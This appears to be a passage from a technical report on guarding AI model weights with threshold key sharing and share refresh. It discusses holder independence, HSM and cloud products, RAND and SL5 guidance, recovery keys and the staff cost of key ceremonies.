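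Suppose staff have removed such an attacker from holder 4, but he kept a copy of its communication key. He blocks holder 4's announcement and sends his own. The other holders receive only one announcement, and they accept it because its signature is valid. If he also replaced the other holders' public keys in holder 4's memory during the break-in, he can answer holder 4 in their names. Signed acknowledgements don't help in that case, because holder 4 would check them with the keys he planted.

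To prevent this, every holder keeps the same public key in read-only memory for the life of the system. Each holder has a share of the matching private key, and the holders refresh these shares like any others. At the start of period 37, for example, holder 4 generates a new key pair and asks the group to sign a certificate saying that the public key belongs to holder 4 for that period. The group signs at most one certificate per holder per period, so if holder 4 receives its certificate, the attacker can't have one in its name for that period. If holder 4 doesn't receive one, it raises an alarm.

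This works if the attacker breaks into only a minority of holders per period and tampers with a limited number of network links. An attacker who floods the links with false keys can keep holders from getting certificates, but the holders then raise alarms. Canetti and colleagues did not know how to guarantee an alarm when an attacker deletes or alters messages on too many links. Lab staff can cover much of this gap by reading the new key's hash over the phone.

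The certificates should have their own shared key, so that nobody can pass one off as a release signature. Only the lab's own machines need to verify them, so Ed25519 and FROST are a convenient choice.

The lab could run a drill in which it gives a red team (people it asks to attack its systems) holder 4's old communication key and control of holder 4's network link. The drill succeeds if the alarm reaches a person, so the alarm needs a route that doesn't pass through that link.

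### Randomness, periods and broadcasts

Canetti and Herzberg, in *Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults*, note that a machine seems to need fresh randomness to regain its security after an intruder leaves. A hardware source in the processor or the HSM can supply it. The machine can also mix in random numbers from the other share holders, which helps as long as the intruder has missed at least one of those numbers.

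A lab can test a holder's random number generator by starting two copies of the holder from the same snapshot and checking that the first numbers they produce differ. This is more useful than statistical tests, which can't show that a generator is safe. A generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key the intruder knows passes them all. The holders can also compare each refresh's commitments with those of earlier periods. If holder 3 publishes the commitments for 81x + 33x² a second time, it has repeated its polynomial, probably because somebody restored the holder from a snapshot.

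Restoring a snapshot also takes a holder back to an earlier period, so each holder should keep the period number in a hardware counter that can only go up, and refuse to work if the number on its disk is lower. The clock can start a refresh, but holders must use the period number to determine which shares belong together, because an intruder who controls the lab's time server could otherwise put holders in different periods. Staff can test both safeguards by restoring an old snapshot of one holder and changing the clock on another.

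The protocols also need every holder to see the same broadcasts. Canetti and colleagues note that holders can achieve this over ordinary links with an agreement protocol. The signed log suggested earlier is not enough by itself, because a hijacked log server could show different versions to different holders. The holders should therefore exchange hashes of the log directly with each other before acting on a message. In the rehearsal group, staff can program one holder to send two versions of a confirmation and check that no other holder erases its old share.

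### Five holders under one administrator

Five holders on five machines count as one if somebody can control them all from one place. The systems that cause this are often the ones a company buys to make its computers easier to manage:

| Shared system | What an intruder who controls it can do | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud owner account | Copy disks and replace machines | Different providers or the lab's own hardware |
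| Identity provider | Log in as any holder's administrator | Separate accounts and hardware tokens for each holder |
| Deployment system | Install software that sends out shares or approves every request | Separate tools, each for fewer than t holders |
| Security monitoring agent | Run commands on every machine | Holders send out logs but accept no commands |
| Backup system | Read stored data and restore old versions | No central backup of holders |
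| Remote-management network | Start machines from other software | A separate network at each site |

Putting an HSM at each holder doesn't solve this. Even if an intruder can't copy the shares, he can use the deployment system to install software that makes three HSMs sign his file or unwrap a data key.

Some standard security advice can also make the holders less independent. RAND includes single sign-on at SL1 because it reduces the number of ways to log in to company systems. That makes sense for email and code repositories, but it would give anyone who took over the identity provider a way into all five holders. At SL3, RAND recommends that machines with encryption keys for weights run nothing less secure and share no hardware with other organisations, which rules out ordinary cloud servers as holders.

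RAND's SL3 also calls for installing critical security updates on production systems within seven days. A lab can meet this deadline while updating one holder at a time. Holder 1 could install the update two days after its release, holder 2 the next day, and so on until holder 5 on the sixth day. The two-day wait would probably keep a malicious package like the Axios one from reaching any of them. If somebody discovered a problem within a day of the first installation, only holder 1 would have the update.

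To check that the holders are independent, the lab can list every account, credential and service that can change a holder's software, read its memory or approve its requests, and count how many holders each one can reach. The count must include indirect routes. For example, an engineer may have a login only on holder 1 but also be able to reset the passwords of the people who run holders 2 and 3. In a 3-of-5 group, a thief who took over that engineer's account could get enough shares to reconstruct the key.

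A red team can look for routes missing from the list. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an outside team employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. To test a threshold group, the team would start with control of two holders and try to gain control of a third.

### What HSMs and cloud services offer

Most HSMs and cloud key services that advertise quorum control require several people to approve the use of one whole key:

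| Product | What several people control | Where the whole key is |
|---|---|---|
| Entrust nShield | Loading a key, with a set number of smart cards | In the module while loaded |
| Thales Luna | Logging in to certain roles, with split credentials | In the module |
| Amazon CloudHSM | Administrative tasks and, for keys set up that way, use of the key | In the module |
| Azure Managed HSM | Opening the backup needed to rebuild the service | In the service |
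| HashiCorp Vault | Starting the server, 3-of-5 by default | In the server's memory after start-up |

Vault and nShield use secret sharing only to protect the key until somebody needs it. The machine then reconstructs the secret, as Shamir's cheque-signing device does. Suppliers change these features often, so a lab should check the current version and ask whether one approval covers a single signature or a whole session.

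Most working implementations of threshold signing with refresh come from companies that protect cryptocurrency. Open-source options include Coinbase's cb-mpc and the Zcash Foundation's FROST software, both of which needed corrections to their refresh code or documentation. Both are libraries, so the lab would still have to write the surrounding service, including the holders' checks, the confirmations and the process for erasing old shares.

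Keeping the shares inside HSMs is difficult for signing because the usual programming interface has no command for a FROST response. Unwrapping is easier because many HSMs can already compute a partial decryption, which uses the same operation as Diffie–Hellman key exchange. On elliptic curves, the standard command returns only one coordinate of the result, so each holder's answer could be either of two points. With three holders, the server has at most eight combinations to try.

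A refresh is harder, because the HSM has to add a number to a stored key, and the usual interface doesn't support this either. The holder's software must therefore briefly handle the old and new shares outside the HSM at every refresh. Entrust and Thales sell modules that can run a customer's own code, which could do the addition inside the module. The lab should ask whether such code affects the module's certification, since certificate authorities require certified hardware for code-signing keys.

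### What current guidance asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes close to requiring a split key. Two people must authorise operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, and for operations on weights, at least one of the two must have the highest internal clearance. A lab can enforce this with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" or with an approval process, so a single HSM with quorum approval would also meet the requirement.

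The version 0.1 draft doesn't include share refresh. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, so the omission doesn't mean that refreshing was considered and rejected. The goal is for labs to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Such an operation might employ the equivalent of 1,000 experts for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

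Rules for weight enclaves would affect where a lab puts its holders. These enclaves are isolated networks that run only tested and signed software, and all systems with direct access to the weights go inside them. A hardware limit on outgoing traffic makes it impractical to send the weights out. Each enclave must be in a single building and can't connect directly to another. If every holder were inside one enclave, a fire or a corrupt site manager could affect them all.

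The lab could instead put holders in the wider protected network, which can span several sites. Thiergart and colleagues require links between those sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. However, the link goes down if either device fails. If two devices are each out of service 0.5% of the time, the link is down about 1% of the time, and a holder that depends on it may miss a refresh. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question.

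Their rule about different suppliers covers only these encryption devices, but the same reasoning applies to the holders' HSMs and operating systems, as the earlier estimates for shared flaws suggest. However, the US government guidance they build on warns that a wider mix of products is harder to manage and can lead to configuration mistakes.

At SL2, RAND recommends that the lab keep its encryption keys in a key management system. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy of the weights. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail. A 3-of-5 group counts as only one layer, because an intruder who controls any three holders doesn't need the other two. RAND's summary lists of measures don't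 include share refresh.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks, and that labs encrypt stored weights and prepare for disasters. It doesn't mention refreshing shares. The brief draws on members' publications and discussions with their security experts, so it gives some idea of what these companies regard as normal practice.

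### Whether AI labs use these schemes

Public documents give little detail about how labs store their keys. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* supports stronger security across the industry and says the company aims to share some of its methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to adopt measures based on RAND's report, including strict access controls, if its models show certain dangerous capabilities. The evaluators gave the plan no credit for measurable security thresholds. Neither this plan nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief shows that any lab splits its keys among holders and refreshes the shares.

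OpenAI's two exposures in the spring of 2026 suggest that it kept its signing keys whole, but they are not evidence of how it protects its weights. Other labs may use threshold schemes without announcing it, since describing how they guard their keys would help attackers.

Labs have faced little outside pressure to adopt such a scheme. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights had occurred by December 2025, and some developers had made no public security commitments. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models before mid-2024.

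### When too many shares are lost

If a 4-of-7 group loses four shares, the remaining three reveal nothing about the key, even to the lab that owns it. Staff should therefore restore the first lost share the same day, even though the group can still use the key without it.

If the lost key was a wrapping key, each model it protects can be read only on servers that have already loaded that model. Such a server could re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but only if its approved software already includes that function, which an intruder could misuse. Otherwise the lab would have to train the model again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

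A lab can guard against this by also wrapping each data key under a separate recovery key, split into shares in five offline safes with a threshold of three. If a thief has a 1% yearly chance of opening any given safe and the lab refreshes the shares every year, this adds about 0.001 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, compared with the 0.03% risk the 4-of-7 group already has from separate break-ins. The holders of the two keys must not share buildings or administrators, or one event could destroy both groups' shares.

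RAND's SL5 measures would rule out such a recovery key, because they include an "irrecoverable key policy" that forbids any alternative way to access or retrieve a key. But the Frontier Model Forum recommends robust backup and disaster recovery. A threshold group can partly meet both aims, because its spare holders protect against loss without creating a second key that opens the weights. A lab aiming for SL5 would have to rely on those holders and keep them far apart. For most other labs, a recovery key seems worth the small added risk of theft.

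An untested recovery key may be missing shares, as the IACR's decryption key was. Once a year, staff should open an old checkpoint using only the written instructions and the contents of the safes. Preferably, the people who do this should not be the ones who wrote the instructions.

### The staff time of ceremonies and refreshes

A signing ceremony for an offline root key might involve five keepers, an operator and two witnesses. If it lasts four hours, it takes 32 hours of staff time, plus travel and preparation. The witnesses follow a written script and record each step, so they can later show that nobody copied a share or signed an extra file.

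ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, holds ceremonies about four times a year for the top-level key that secures the domain name system. In February 2020, it postponed one by four days because a safe wouldn't open. A lab should open its safes well before a signature is due and choose keepers who don't all travel together.

Weekly refreshes need little attention when they go well, but reinstalling seven holders before each one means 364 reinstalls a year. If two people spend half an hour on each, that comes to 364 hours, or about nine weeks for one full-time employee. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present in protected areas at all times, so a lab following their rules couldn't save time by sending one person.

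Automating the reinstalls would save most of this time, but if one tool could reinstall all seven holders, an intruder who controlled it could take over all seven. The lab could instead use three tools run by different teams, with one tool handling three holders and the others handling two each. An intruder who took over any one tool would then get at most three shares, which is below the threshold of four.
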